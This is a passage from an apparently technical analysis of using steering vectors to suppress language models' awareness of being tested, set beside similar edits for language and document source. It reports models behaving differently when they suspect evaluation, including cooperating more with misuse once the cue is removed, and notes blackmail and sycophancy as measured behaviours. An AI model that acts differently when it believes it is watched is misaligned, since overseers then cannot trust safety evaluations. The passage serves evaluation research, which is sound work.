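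Another control uses the same pairs of prompts but reverses the sign of each difference at random before averaging. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines how much of the target direction this control retains, which can be a lot. Suppose each of 100 differences consists of the target v plus an unrelated vector of the same length. Random signs typically leave about 10 more differences pointing one way than the other, so the sum contains about 10v. The unrelated vectors add up to a vector about 10 times as long as each of them, so the target still accounts for about half of the control's squared length after rescaling. Reversing exactly half of the differences avoids this because v then cancels out.

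#### Influence of the cue or damage to caution?

If a model cooperates with misuse more often after the edit, it may have been refusing because it detected a test. The edit may also have directly weakened its suspicion or caution. Anthropic adds in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested. It would then consider this with real users too, so removing the cue would make the test less realistic.

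In Opus 4.6, misuse increased but blackmail and sycophancy did not, which is evidence against general damage. This pattern doesn't show whether the model lost a test cue or lost caution about requests, because either loss would mainly affect refusals.

Some evidence suggests that the test cue overlaps with other concepts. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with directions from a sparse autoencoder. Directions related to sycophancy increased awareness of being tested about as much as directions related to scheming did. According to a reply to Hua, a vector that stops a model from mentioning tests may also reduce its willingness to say controversial things or discuss what influences its decisions.

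Measures of the cue also disagree. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe from prompts that did or did not describe the situation as a test. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the judgements of a model that describes activations in words, so at least one of the two measures must be responding to something other than the cue much of the time.

The cue also depends on the content of the situation. According to the second measure and the model's own statements, Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of audit turns, compared with about 0.3% (seven of roughly 2,700) in real coding sessions within the company. Unstated awareness was especially common when a scenario involved a threat of shutdown, great autonomy with high stakes, or the discovery of unethical information. Real situations of these kinds might trigger it too, but coding sessions rarely include them.

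A model may suspect that it is being tested because of the task or because the environment seems artificial. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes these two effects using tasks from the institute's everyday work with a coding assistant. If the same tasks occur in tests and in real use, the suspicion they cause occurs in both and does not make the test misleading. An evaluator then needs to remove only the effect of the environment.

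Researchers could check for damage directly by applying the same edit while the model responds to harmful requests in real conversations where it shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the model complies more often there too, the edit has weakened its caution, since there was no test cue to remove. This could easily happen, because the method subtracts the same vector whether or not the cue is present.

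Building vectors from better comparisons would also help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker more often when the prompt suggests an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can test a deployed model too. A vector that contrasts tests with deployment may therefore miss part of the cue. In this model, vectors also worked less well than written instructions.

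An evaluator who can name the concepts mixed into a vector can try to separate them. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post from September 2026, does this for a direction that represents grading by a machine. It separates the contrast between machine and human graders from the contrast between grading for correctness and grading for quality, then steers with each and with a random vector of the same norm as the original. An evaluator could separate "this is a test" from "this request is suspicious" in the same way, using prompts that vary one while holding the other fixed.

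### Comparing the three cases

| | Language | Document source | Test cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Translations of the same court summary | Summaries of the same case; no pairs for the topic data | Short prompts that state or deny that there is a test |
| Real dependence | Little in the court data | Probably some, since sources cover different topics | Strong, since tests contain more dangerous situations |
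| Readout | Frozen, but only compares edited embeddings | Frozen, but only compares edited embeddings | Frozen, non-linear layers of the model |
| Main gain | Up to 65 points in finding the translation | Up to 37 points in finding the matching summary | Fewer mentions of being tested |
| Damage | Not measured separately | At most 0.009 on 16 unrelated benchmarks | Unclear, because more misuse could be a finding or damage |

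The pairs for test cues state outright what a model in a real test has to infer from small details, even though they look the cleanest because the two prompts differ in only a few words. A reply to Hua suggests taking real user requests and building a closely matched test from each. Hua doubts that current open models could distinguish the two versions. If they can't, the pairs would give no usable direction for those models, though there would also be less need for one in such tests.

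Removing document source improved results on the topic data, even though bills and newspapers probably differ in subject as well as style, which would make source and topic dependent. The researchers could measure the net effect because every document had a topic label. For a safety test, the equivalent label would be the model's behaviour in the same situation if it were real, and nobody has that. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether an edit that increases misuse has made the test more or less accurate.

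The conditions also vary together across the three cases, so comparing the cases can't show which condition matters most. Comparisons within a case are more informative. The English news articles had the same readout and operation as the court summaries, but most outlets had too few articles for a reliable average, and the gain disappeared. Language directions show that the readout matters. Removing them greatly improved the comparison of embeddings. In a language model, however, later computation is non-linear and each word affects the next, and adding the directions to the activations changed the odds of single words without reliably changing the language of the text.
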